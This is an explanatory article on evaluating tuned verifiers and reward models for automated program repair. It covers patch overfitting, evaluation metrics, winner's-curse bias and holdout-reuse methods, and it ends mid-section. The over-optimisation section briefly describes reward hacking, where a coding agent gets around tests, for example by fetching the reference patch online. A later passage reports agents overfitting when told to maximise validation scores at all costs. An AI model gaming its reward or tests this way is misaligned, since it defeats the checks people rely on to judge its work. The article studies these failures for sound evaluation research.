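# Held-out evaluation and overfitting in tuned verifiers and reward models for program repair

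## What is a tuned verifier for program repair, and how can it overfit?

In program repair, software writes a code change, called a patch, to fix a reported bug. A repair system often writes many patches for a single bug, and most of them may be wrong, so it needs a verifier, which is anything that scores patches or accepts some and rejects others. A verifier can be a test suite, a trained model, or a checklist that a language model fills in.

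Nearly every verifier has settings that its builders tuned, meaning they chose them by checking how well the verifier did on patches whose correctness they already knew. A tuned verifier tends to judge those patches better than new ones, so its score on them is a poor guide to its score on others. The long-standing statistical remedy is to set some patches aside, keep them from influencing any of the builders' choices, and measure the finished verifier on them.

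Program repair predates language models. *Program Repair* (Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury, 2022) divides the methods into search, which tries edits from a defined space until one works; constraint solving, which derives a logical condition from the tests and then builds code that meets it; and learning from human-written patches. Recent systems are mostly language-model agents that read a repository, run commands, edit files and submit a patch. The model or agent that writes the patches is called the policy. It works on one issue at a time, where an issue is a reported bug together with its repository. Much of the research below uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 human-checked issues from real Python projects. A patch counts as resolving an issue if it passes hidden tests.

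### One bug, three patches

Lyu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Programming*, give an example small enough to hold in the head. A program should square its input, but its author wrote `output = input + input`. Two tests exist: an input of 2 must give 4, and an input of 3 must give 9. The buggy program passes the first by luck and fails the second, returning 6. Consider three patches:

```
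Patch A:  output = input * input;
Patch B:  if (input == 2) output = 4;
          else if (input == 3) output = 9;
Patch C:  output = input + 2;
```

Patch C returns 5 for an input of 3, so it fails the tests. Patches A and B both pass the two tests, but B is useless for every other number. Researchers call both patches plausible because they pass the available tests, but only A is correct. *ComPass* (2026), which deals with automatic patch assessment, counts a patch as correct if it is equivalent in meaning to the fix the developer intended. The two tests can't distinguish A from B. A third test (5 must give 25) would, though someone could then write a longer version of B with a line for 5.

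*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018), a study of the repair tool Nopol, identifies two ways a plausible patch can be wrong. The patch may fix only some of the inputs that the bug affected, or it may break inputs that used to work. Patch B does both, since it leaves 4 and 5 unfixed and breaks 0, which the buggy program handled correctly because 0 + 0 equals 0 × 0.

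### Verifiers that run code and verifiers that read it

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) sorts verifiers into two classes. Execution-based verifiers run the patched program, usually against tests. Execution-free verifiers read the patch, or the record of how the agent arrived at it, without running anything.

The execution-based verifier in *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) works in the usual way. A second agent looks at the issue and the repository and writes a script of ten new tests. The verifier also runs the project's existing tests, and any patch that does worse on those than the best candidate scores zero. The remaining patches score one point for each new test they pass. The weakness is that patches can tie, as with patches A and B. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the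 top-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones. On a small share of issues, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

An execution-free verifier gives a finer score and doesn't need a working copy of the software, which is often the part that takes the most resources. *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model judges a patch in under a second on average, while the benchmark's own tests take 56 seconds. Jain and colleagues gave their verifier the agent's full record, including its running commentary. When they retrained the verifier on the patch alone, the share of issues for which it picked a correct patch out of 26 fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. Part of its skill therefore came from the commentary, where an agent can claim that a fix works whether or not it does.

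Later designs try to prevent this. Xu and colleagues show their model four candidate patches together, with no tests or agent record, so that a flaw in one stands out against the others. Raghavendra and colleagues have an agent explore the repository and write a checklist for the issue, weighting each item from 1 to 3. A language model then marks each item 0 or 1, and the patch's score is the total weight of the items it satisfies divided by the total weight of all items. For example, a patch that satisfies items of weight 3 and 2 but misses one of weight 1 scores 5/6, or 0.83.

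It is not settled whether verifiers that run tests work better than verifiers that only read. Jain and colleagues found that the two kinds nearly tied on SWE-bench Verified, levelling off around 43%, while a hybrid that added their scores reached 51%. More recent comparisons favour verifiers that only read. With one policy, Raghavendra and colleagues resolved 54.2% of issues using checklists and 49.0% using generated tests. However, the checklist verifier was their own, and a test-based verifier is limited by the agent that writes its tests.

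Verifiers of either family have two uses. One is choosing among candidate patches. The policy writes several patches for an issue, and the system submits the one with the highest score. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that choosing among sixteen patches per issue raised the share of issues resolved from 20.6%, with a single attempt, to 32.0%. A perfect verifier would have reached 42.8% with the same patches.

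A verifier's other use is to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The policy writes patches for training issues, the verifier scores them, and training updates the policy's parameters to make high-scoring output more likely. In the simplest version, each patch changes the parameters in proportion to its score, so the size of every score matters, whereas choosing among patches depends only on which one scores highest. *CodeMidas* (2026) describes an agent trained on test results alone, with no learned verifier. Xu and colleagues trained a policy only on their model's verdicts, which raised it to 26.2% on SWE-bench Verified, ten points above where it started. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by adding a model's score between 0 and 1 to a base of 1 if the patch passes the tests, 0 if it fails them, and −0.5 if the agent never finished. The policy trained on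 this combined reward resolved 54.8% of issues, against 51.8% for tests alone.

### How YES and NO become a score

A reward model is a trained verifier that outputs a numerical score. Pan and colleagues used a common recipe to train one for coding agents. They had policies attempt many training issues, kept the full record of each attempt, and labeled it by running the issue's tests on the final patch. They then fine-tuned a language model on 1,318 successful and 1,318 unsuccessful attempts to answer YES after a successful attempt and NO after an unsuccessful one.

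When the verifier is in use, nobody needs the word it would write. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the score comes from two of them:

r = p(YES) / (p(YES) + p(NO))

Suppose the model gives YES a probability of 0.60 and NO a probability of 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over all other outputs. The score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Dividing by the sum excludes the other outputs and keeps the score between 0 and 1. Because models output log-probabilities, papers often write the same formula as exp(l_y) / (exp(l_y) + exp(l_n)), where l_y and l_n are the log-probabilities of YES and NO. The score depends only on the difference between them. It is 0.5 when they are equal and 0.75 when l_y is about 1.1 higher.

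The result looks like a probability of correctness, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it is one. Shum and colleagues used the same formula and tested how closely the scores matched observed success rates. The scores of a model trained on 500 examples differed from those rates by 0.48 on average, about seven times the error of a model trained on 100,000.

### What can be tuned

Tuning covers any choice that a person or an algorithm makes using labelled patches. Training sets the reward model's billions of parameters this way, and a finished verifier contains many other such choices.

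Some tuning choices concern how the model learns. Pan and colleagues compared updating all of the model's parameters with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added ones. With eight candidates, LoRA resolved 29.8% of issues and full updating resolved 27.2%. They also varied whose attempts went into the training data. The verifier stayed near 22% when trained only on attempts by other companies' models, and reached 27% with a mixture that included attempts by their own policy. Shum and colleagues tried five ratios of successful to unsuccessful attempts, seven combinations of data sources, and five limits on the length of record the model can read. Changing the length limit alone moved the result from 66.8% to 74.4%. Developers also have to choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training.

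Other choices are made outside the model, including the wording of the prompt, the number of tests to generate, and the weights on a checklist. Jain and colleagues raised their hybrid's result from 49.8% to 51.0% by letting it consider only the *n* patches that the reading model ranked highest. A verifier that must accept or reject a patch also needs a threshold. When Raghavendra and colleagues compared their checklists with the benchmark's tests, they counted a score of 0.7 or more as acceptance.

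Composite rewards add a further layer, since someone must decide how much each ingredient counts. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, train a policy to write both a patch and a test for it, with this reward:

R = 3.0 × CORRECT + 1.0 × VERIF + 0.4 × EDIT + 0.2 × PROCESS

CORRECT is 1 if the patch passes the issue's own tests and 0 otherwise. VERIF runs from −0.5 to 1.5 and measures how well the policy's test catches wrong patches. EDIT and PROCESS each run from 0 to 1. EDIT rewards editing in the right place, and PROCESS rewards reproducing the bug before fixing it. The weight of 3.0 on CORRECT ensures that a correct patch always outscores an incorrect one. The other terms can add at most 2.1 and subtract at most 0.5, so a correct patch earns at least 2.5 and an incorrect one at most 2.1. If the weight were 2.0, a wrong patch with an excellent test could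 outscore a correct patch with a bad one. VERIF also has its own constants, including a bonus of 0.5 for a test that catches every wrong variant and a penalty of 0.5 for one that accepts a wrong patch. The argument about ranges rules out some values for all these numbers but leaves many others open, and the natural way to choose among them is to try a few and compare the results.

### Tuning, validation and held-out sets

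The tuning set is all the data that influenced any of these choices. It usually consists of a training set and a validation set. An algorithm fits the model's parameters on the training set. People then compare versions of the verifier on the validation set to choose the checkpoint, the threshold or the weights. The validation set isn't an independent test, even though the model never trained on it, because the chosen version is the one that did best on it.

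The held-out set consists of data that influenced no choice whatever. Its only job is to measure the verifier once everything is fixed. The generalisation gap is the score on the tuning set minus the score on the held-out set. (For measures where lower is better, such as an error rate, the sign flips.)

Published work uses "held out" more loosely. Mohsin and colleagues trained on 230 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified and evaluated on the other 270, of which 90 came from repositories absent from the training data. But they had already studied all 500 to find out where agents go wrong, and they developed the method from that study. They disclose this, writing, "Held-out means excluded from SFT and RL training", the two stages in which the policy learns. The 270 issues are therefore held out from training but not from the design of the method. Shum and colleagues compared their data ratios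 and length limits on SWE-bench Verified and then reported the finished verifier's results on the same benchmark, so it served as a validation set for those choices. Choosing among five ratios probably inflates a result far less than fitting billions of parameters would, but there is still some inflation, and the benchmark alone cannot show how much.

### Three failures with one name

The word "overfitting" turns up in this field for three different problems, and each needs different data to detect.

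Patch B is an example of patch overfitting, in which a patch passes the tests that guided its production but is wrong in general. Overfitting is detected by running further tests that the repair system never used, or by having a person read the code. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) says that such patches can fail on "held out tests". Here "held out" refers to tests for a single bug, and a patch can overfit in this way even if no verifier was tuned. Earlier studies of older repair tools found that more than 70% of their patches were overfitting.

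A verifier overfits when it is fitted so closely to the labelled patches in its tuning set that it judges them better than comparable new patches. One can detect this by computing the same performance measure on the tuning set and on a held-out set of labelled patches, then looking at the gap. The two sets need to be comparable because performance may drop simply because the new patches come from a different agent or from harder issues. A verifier with no gap can still be useless, for example if it gives every patch a score of 0.5.

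Over-optimisation occurs when a policy is fitted to its verifier. Selecting or training harder against the verifier keeps raising the score, while real correctness stalls or falls. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats the deliberate form, reward hacking, as a special case of the false positive, in which an incorrect solution passes the tests. Ordinary false positives arise from gaps in the tests, whereas a reward-hacking agent looks for ways around them, for instance by fetching the reference patch from the internet. An untuned test suite can fail in this way too. Detecting the failure requires new patches from the policy *after* optimisation, judged by something other than the verifier that supplied the reward. Held-out patches collected beforehand will not reveal it, because the policy that produced them had not yet learned to exploit the verifier. Xu and colleagues list this among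 the limits of their verifier, whose parameters stay fixed while the policy it rewards keeps changing.

One of these failures can also lead to another. Suppose someone labels training data for a reward model by running the two tests from the squaring example. Patch B passes both and is labeled a success, so the model learns to score similar patches highly. A policy trained against the model will then produce more of them.

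### The measures, on ten patches

Suppose a verifier has scored two patches for each of five issues, and hidden tests have supplied the labels.

| Issue | First patch | Second patch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, correct | 0.35, incorrect |
| 2 | 0.85, incorrect | 0.75, correct |
| 3 | 0.25, incorrect | 0.65, correct |
| 4 | 0.45, correct | 0.15, incorrect |
| 5 | 0.55, incorrect | 0.05, incorrect |

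**Resolve rate** is the fraction of issues whose submitted patch passes the hidden tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a patch passes if the tests that exposed the bug now succeed and the tests that succeeded before still do. If the system submits the first patch each time, without using the verifier, it resolves issues 1 and 4, so its resolve rate is 2/5, or 40%.

**Best@K** is the share of issues whose highest-scoring patch out of K is correct. In the table, K is 2. The verifier picks a correct patch for issues 1, 3 and 4, so Best@2 is 3/5, or 60%. On issue 2 it scores the incorrect patch higher, and issue 5 has no correct patch. Shum and colleagues call this metric RM@K, and Mohsin and colleagues call it Selected@K. It cannot exceed Pass@K, the share of issues with at least one correct candidate, which is 80% in the table. Mohsin and colleagues divide Best@K by Pass@K to get selection efficiency,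 here 0.75. This is useful because Best@K rises when the policy improves, even if the verifier has not.

**AUC** is the fraction of pairs of one correct and one incorrect patch in which the correct patch scores higher, with a tie counting as half. The four correct and six incorrect patches form 24 pairs. The verifier ranks 20 of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.83, while guessing would give 0.5. Three of the four mistakes involve the incorrect patch that scored 0.85. Only four of the 24 pairs compare patches for the same issue, and Best@K depends only on such comparisons, so the two measures can easily disagree.

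**Calibration error** measures whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. One sorts the patches into bins by score, takes the difference between the average score and the share of correct patches in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

calibration error = Σ (patches in bin / all patches) × |average score in bin − share correct in bin|

With five bins of width 0.2, each bin holds two patches. From the lowest bin to the highest, the differences are 0.10, 0.30, 0, 0.30 and 0.40, which average 0.22. In the top bin, the verifier's average score is 0.90 and half the patches are correct. Shum and colleagues use ten bins, which is reasonable for their 16,000 attempts. Here, ten bins would hold one patch each and raise the error to 0.34, so the measure needs a good deal of data to be stable. Unlike Best@2 and AUC, it also depends on the scores' values and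 not only their order. Halving every score in the table would leave Best@2 and AUC unchanged, but a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 would then accept nothing.

The last two measures need such a threshold. At 0.5, the verifier accepts five of the ten patches: three correct and two incorrect.

**Precision** = correct patches accepted / all patches accepted = 3/5, or 0.60.

**False acceptance rate** = incorrect patches accepted / all incorrect patches = 2/6, or 0.33.

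Precision measures how far a developer can trust an accepted patch. Unlike the false acceptance rate, it depends on the share of incorrect patches among the candidates. If every incorrect patch in the table appeared twice, precision would drop to 3/7, or 0.43, while the false acceptance rate would stay at 0.33. The same thing happens in real data. The trained verifier of Mohsin and colleagues rejected 87.4% of incorrect patches, a false acceptance rate of 12.6%, but its precision was only 41.7%.

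Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 makes the verifier reject the incorrect patch that scored 0.55 without rejecting any more correct ones. Precision rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and the false acceptance rate halves to 0.17. But this gain depends on no correct patch happening to score between 0.5 and 0.6, and one might in the next ten patches. Anyone who picks 0.6 for this reason has used the ten patches as a tuning set, and can no longer report 0.75 as the expected precision on new patches.

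## Why do scores on the tuning data come out too high?

In the ten-patch example, the threshold of 0.6 did better by chance. Every finite set of patches contains chance patterns, and tuning favours the settings that happen to fit them. This can happen at two stages, as Cawley and Talbot (2010) pointed out in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*. An algorithm can fit a model's parameters to the chance patterns, and a person who then compares several trained models can pick one that scored well by luck. Either way, the score on the tuning set is higher than the score to expect on new patches. Statisticians call the difference "optimism" and can calculate it in simple cases.

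### Fitting parameters to noise

Suppose a verifier sorts patches into 100 groups using only an irrelevant feature, such as the last two digits of an identification number. Each group has one parameter, which determines whether the verifier accepts or rejects every patch in that group. The tuning set holds 500 patches, five per group, and each patch has a 50% chance of being correct, whatever its group. Training sets each parameter to match the majority of its group's five labels.

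The labels in a group behave like five coin flips. They split 5–0 with probability 1/16, 4–1 with probability 5/16 and 3–2 with probability 10/16, so the number of patches on the majority side is, on average:

(5 × 1 + 4 × 5 + 3 × 10) / 16 = 3.44

The trained verifier therefore classifies 3.44 out of five tuning patches correctly on average, or 69%, but only half of new patches. The tuning score is 19 points too high entirely because the parameters were fitted to chance majorities in the tuning data.

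The same procedure would score 54% on the tuning set with five groups of 100 patches, and 100% with 500 groups of one patch each. Unless the groups are tiny, the optimism for *k* groups and *n* patches is about 0.4 × √(k/n). Adding parameters therefore raises the optimism, and halving it by adding data takes four times as many patches.

This formula doesn't apply to real reward models, because they don't keep a separate parameter for each group, but they have the same problem. A model with billions of parameters can store the labels of all 2,636 attempts on which Pan and colleagues trained their reward model, so it could score perfectly on those attempts without any skill at all. The textbook chapter *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* calls this bias "obvious" for any model that can fit its training data closely. Developers know this, so they compare versions on a separate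 validation set, but that comparison introduces an upward bias of its own.

### Keeping the best of many versions

Suppose the validation set has 500 issues, and a verifier's true Best@K, over an endless supply of similar issues, is 50%. Its measured Best@K will miss the true value by a random amount. The typical size of the miss is the standard error, which for a true rate *p* and *n* independent issues is

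standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points.

About two measurements in three will fall between 47.8% and 52.2%.

Suppose a developer tries 50 versions with different prompts, checkpoints and weights. To isolate the effect of choosing among them, assume that every version has a true Best@K of exactly 50% and that their errors are independent. The 50 scores will average about 50%, but the developer keeps the highest. The largest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation here is 2.24 points, so the highest score will be about 2.25 × 2.24 = 5.0 points too high. The developer will see about 55% but get 50% on new issues. Each score is unbiased on its own, so the bias comes from choosing the highest.

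Versions of one verifier rarely have independent errors in their scores. Two versions that differ only in a prompt will pick the same patch for most issues, so an unusually easy set of issues raises both scores. This shared error doesn't affect which version scores highest and averages to zero, so only the part of the error specific to each version inflates the top score. If the errors correlate at 0.8, that part has a standard deviation of 2.24 × √(1 − 0.8) = 1.0 point, and the best of 50 versions scores only a little over 2.2 points too high on average.

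Even so, the inflation is large enough to matter when gains are small. Jain and colleagues gained 1.2 points on 500 issues by limiting how many patches their hybrid verifier considered. If four limits were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the highest-scoring one would beat their average by 1.0 point through luck alone.

Versions usually do differ in quality, and then part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the split. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the versions' true quality and *e* that of their separate errors. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²), and the fraction of the winner's lead that is real is

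s² / (s² + e²).

Suppose the true quality of 50 versions has a standard deviation of 2 points, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2.24 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(4 + 5) = 3 points, so the winner scores about 2.25 × 3 = 6.7 points above the average. True quality accounts for 4/9 of the variance in scores, so the developer who chooses the winner gains about 3.0 points but will report a gain of 6.7.

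### Bounds for versions fixed in advance

These averages assume normal errors and a known correlation. A cruder method needs neither. For one verifier, fixed before anyone looks at the issues, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the measured score misses the true one by ε or more:

P(|measured − true| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

It requires only that each issue contributes a value between 0 and 1 and that the issues are independent draws. To get a 95% guarantee, set the right-hand side to δ = 0.05 and solve for ε. With 500 issues,

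ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) = √(3.69 / 1000) = 0.061, or 6.1 points.

The normal approximation would give 4.4 points. Hoeffding's inequality is looser because it holds for any true rate and any number of issues.

For *m* versions, the union bound adds up the separate risks. The probability that at least one of the *m* scores is off by ε or more can't exceed the sum of the *m* individual probabilities, so each version gets a share δ/m of the permitted risk:

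ε = √(ln(2m/δ) / 2n)

For 50 versions, this comes to 8.7 points. The guarantee covers all 50 scores at once, so it covers the score of the version the developer picks, no matter how they pick it.

| Versions compared on 500 issues | Average optimism, independent errors | Average optimism, errors correlated at 0.8 | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
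| 50 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.2 | 10.3 |

The bound depends on the number of versions only through its logarithm, so going from 50 to 1,000 versions adds less than two points. A large test set can therefore be reused for many models. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) calculate in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that 257,397 image classifiers of typical accuracy could be tested on the same 50,000 images, with a 95% chance that every score is within one point of the classifier's true accuracy.

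### When each version builds on the last result

The union bound applies here only if someone could write down the list of 50 verifiers before seeing how any of them does on the 500 issues. Ordinary tuning breaks this condition. When a developer studies the failures of version 1 and adds a checklist item to prevent them, version 2 depends on those issues. Version 2 is then no longer a fixed verifier, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it, and the sum in the union bound is no longer meaningful.

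A developer who sees only one accuracy figure per version, and never the patches themselves, can still end up with a score 10 points too high. Suppose 51 verifiers accept or reject 500 patches by coin flip, and half the patches are correct. Each verifier's accuracy will land about 1.8 points above or below 50%. The developer reverses the decisions of every verifier that scored under 50%, then builds version 52 as a majority vote of all 51. Each voter is now right on about 51.8% of these patches, and the majority vote is right on about 60%. On new patches, the vote is still no better than a coin flip. The 10-point error exceeds the 8.7 points that the union bound would allow for 52 versions fixed in advance.

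Mania and colleagues give the general rates. With *k* models fixed in advance, the worst error grows in proportion to √(log k / n). When an analyst combines models based on their results, as in the vote, it can grow in proportion to √(k/n). The verifier with one parameter per group had optimism of the same form, and for much the same reason, because every result the developer acts on works like another parameter fitted to the data.

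### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) demonstrated the problem on random data. The training and holdout sets each had 10,000 examples, and each example had 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations. It scored over 63% on the holdout set, though any classifier's true accuracy was 50%. Cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and test data, would not have fixed this, because the analyst would still have chosen the attributes and judged the classifier on the same examples.

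Their remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the holdout set. The analyst can use the training data freely, but can only submit a model to the algorithm and receive a number back. For each submission, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It computes the model's score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold (0.04 in the experiment, blurred with random noise), it returns the training score.
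3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

As long as a model generalises, the analyst learns from the holdout set only that its training and holdout scores agree. When a model doesn't generalise, the noise hides the contribution of any individual example. The proof uses differential privacy, which ensures that replacing one example hardly changes the probabilities of the possible answers. Later models therefore can't depend much on the particular examples in the holdout set. In the experiment on random data, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting and estimated the classifier's accuracy to within the threshold. A holdout set used this way is still tuning data, because it influences choices, but its influence is small enough to bound.

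The guarantee requires a lot of data. By the theorem of Dwork and colleagues, a developer needs about 1.3 million holdout examples to keep scores within 10 points of the truth, with 95% confidence, over 50 adaptively designed versions, even with a budget that a single overfitted version would use up. If the 50 versions are fixed in advance, the union bound requires only 380 examples. SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues, so the formal guarantee is impractical for program repair. The experiment used weaker settings than the proof requires, so the method can evidently help where the theorem doesn't apply, but nobody knows in advance how much. Dwork and colleagues also cite proofs that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm with *n* holdout examples can accurately answer more than roughly *n*² adaptive questions from an analyst who is trying to defeat it.

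Other methods restrict the feedback instead of adding noise to it. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a leaderboard for machine learning competitions that releases a new score only when a submission clearly improves on the previous best. This method can also need a lot of data. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) puts the requirement at a million examples for an error of 0.01, though its analysis leaves open whether the Ladder does better in practice.

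Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, go further and return a single bit, "improved" or "not improved". This makes the union bound usable again. A developer who sees only these bits can follow a limited number of paths, and each leads to a version that could in principle have been worked out without the validation data, so the bound can cover all those versions at once. Over 50 submissions, there are about 14 million ways to arrive at a seventh improvement. The number of paths affects the bound only through its logarithm, so with 5,000 validation examples the bound rises from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. With 500 examples, it rises from 7.5 to 14.9 points. If the developer saw exact scores on 500 issues, each answer could take 501 values, and there would be 501⁴⁹ paths to the fiftieth version. The bound would then be about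 56 points, too loose to rule out even severe overfitting.

In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, AI agents that received only one bit of feedback did as well as agents that saw full scores. The agents developed models for eight tasks, including a reward model trained on human preferences. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) extend the counting argument to searches that test several candidates in each round. They had a language model improve a classifier of forest types over 200 rounds, using 2,000 evaluation examples throughout. Across 30 runs, a rule that always adopted the highest-scoring candidate accepted 75 changes that brought no real improvement, about a fifth of all the changes it accepted. Their method accepted no such changes and reached nearly the same final gain, 7.02 points against 7.04. Neither group tried its method on verifiers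 for program repair.

### How much optimism to expect

In practice, adaptive tuning usually causes much less overfitting than the worst case. In the one-bit runs of Bertran and colleagues, validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points on the five classification tasks. Severe overfitting appeared only when the agents could read the validation examples and were told to maximise the validation score at all costs. In those runs, the gap exceeded 10% at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

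Similarity between models is part of the explanation. Mania and colleagues compared 66 image classifiers and found that two of them were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. That implies a correlation of about 0.6. In the example of 50 versions, this correlation would cut the optimism from 5.0 points to 3.2.

Hu and Tang found much larger overestimates. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite its own instructions, keeping a rewrite if it scored higher on a small, fixed set of questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on 600 unseen questions by 13 to 20 points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. They also tested a newer model that started from good instructions. With 16 questions, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but true accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one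 and stayed level on the other.

The size of the validation set probably accounts for much of the disagreement, since Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 examples for every task. A benchmark of 500 issues is much closer in size to the sets Hu and Tang used. If the excess shrinks with the square root of the number of items, Hu and Tang's results suggest an excess of roughly 1 to 4 points for 500 issues. This is only a rough guide, because their tasks were classifying questions and solving maths problems. They also tried to correct for the excess by scoring the first and last versions on 64 questions that the search had never used. This removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. Published work on repair verifiers varies widely in whether it sets such data aside.

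### The winning patch's score

The same bias arises each time a noisy verifier is used to choose among patches. A language model that grades a patch twice may give it 0.7 and then 0.5. Suppose four patches would each average 0.60 over many gradings, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If each is graded once, the highest of the four scores will average 0.70. Best@K avoids this bias because hidden tests decide whether the chosen patch counts as correct. But the bias will mislead anyone who uses the winning patch's score to estimate its quality, or who compares policies by the average score of their winning patches.

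*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) describes a test in which a verifier chose among 32 answers to each school maths problem. The chosen answer was right on 77% of problems when the verifier's verdicts were perfect, but on only 53% when 10% of them were flipped at random. Yet even if all 32 answers to a problem are wrong, the chance that none is mistakenly marked "correct" is 0.9³², or about 3%, so the chosen answer would have been marked "correct" on at least 96% of problems.

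Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, study how to remove this bias when the verifier has scored each patch several times. Take two patches with three scores each:

| | Score 1 | Score 2 | Score 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.63 |
| Patch 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.60 |

The obvious procedure picks patch 1 and reports 0.63. Holdout Best-of-N instead uses two of the columns to choose and the remaining one to evaluate, and rotates through the three possibilities:

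- Columns 1 and 2 favour patch 1 (0.75 against 0.55). Its score in column 3 is 0.4.
- Columns 2 and 3 favour patch 2 (0.65 against 0.50). Its score in column 1 is 0.5.
- Columns 3 and 1 favour patch 1 (0.65 against 0.60). Its score in column 2 is 0.6.

The estimate is the average of the three evaluations, 0.50. A single estimate can be too high or too low, but the method is unbiased because each patch is evaluated with a score that wasn't used to choose it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, apply the same idea to benchmark items. They repeatedly split the items, weight a fixed shortlist of prompts by their scores on one part, and evaluate the weighted shortlist on the other.

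The estimate of 0.50 is for a selector that uses two scores per patch, but the system in use may use all three. Shah and Li prove that, given a table of *K* independent scores per patch and no other knowledge of how the scores vary, an unbiased estimate exists only for selectors that use fewer than *K* scores.

In the simplest case, each patch has one verdict, accept or reject, and the selector picks the patch with the better verdict, breaking ties at random. Suppose the verifier accepts patch 1 with probability *p* and never accepts patch 2. Patch 1 wins whenever the verifier accepts it and half the time otherwise, so it wins with probability (1 + p)/2. The winner's expected score is then p(1 + p)/2, which contains *p*². An estimate based on a single verdict equals some value *a* after an acceptance and *b* after a rejection. Its average, ap + b(1 − p), is linear in *p*, so it cannot equal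 p(1 + p)/2 for every *p*. In general, the average of an estimate based on *K* verdicts can contain powers of *p* only up to *K*. If the selector uses *J* verdicts, the winner's expected score contains the power J + 1, because *J* verdicts are needed to choose the patch and one more to score it. An unbiased estimate therefore requires *J* to be smaller than *K*.

Removing the bias also makes the estimate less precise. For normally distributed scores with variance σ², the worst-case squared error of an unbiased estimate shrinks only in proportion to σ²/√K when the selector uses K − 1 scores, while that of a biased estimate can shrink in proportion to σ²/K. With two equally good patches and 16 scores each, Shah and Li's formulas give a mean squared error of 0.118σ² for Holdout Best-of-N and 0.063σ² for reporting the higher average.

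So the biased estimate may be the better guess on a single issue. But a benchmark averages over many issues, which reduces random error but not bias. Over 500 such issues, the typical error of the unbiased estimate falls to about 0.015σ, while the biased estimate stays about 0.14σ too high.

If the verifier is still available, it is easier to choose the winner with all *K* scores, then run the verifier on it once more and record only the new score. For 16 patches with three scores each, this takes 49 verifier calls instead of 48, and the estimate is unbiased for the selector in use.

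Both methods assume that repeated scores of a patch are independent. Shah and Li simulated scores that share part of their error, with eight scores per patch and noise of 0.4. A correlation of 0.1 made the estimate 0.04 too high, and one of 0.8 made it 0.24 too high. They used only synthetic scores, so it remains untested how closely scores from real language-model judges meet the assumption.

Even when it holds, these methods recover the average score the verifier would give the patch, not the probability that the patch is correct. The patch described earlier returned the right squares for 2 and 3 and nothing for any other number. If a verifier gives it about 0.9 every time, a fresh score will also be about 0.9. A reward model that computes its score from the probabilities of YES and NO normally returns the same number on every run, so rerunning it adds no information. More scores from the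 same verifier can't expose an error that it makes consistently, and stronger selection makes such errors more harmful. Finding them requires a label from another source, such as hidden tests or a person who reads the code.

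## How should patches be divided between tuning and held-out sets?

A held-out patch tests a verifier fairly only if the tuning set doesn't contain the same answer in another form. Shuffling all the patches and setting aside every tenth one, the simplest method, works badly in program repair because labelled patches are related. Several tools attempt the same bug and several bugs come from the same project, so shuffling puts related patches in both sets.

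### Why a random split leaks

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Is this Change the Answer to that Problem?*, give the example of two Java conditions, `if (dataset == null)` and `if ((dataset) == null)`, which mean the same thing because the extra parentheses are redundant. Their deduplication script compared patches as strings, so it would keep both. Such pairs typically come from different repair tools working on the same bug.

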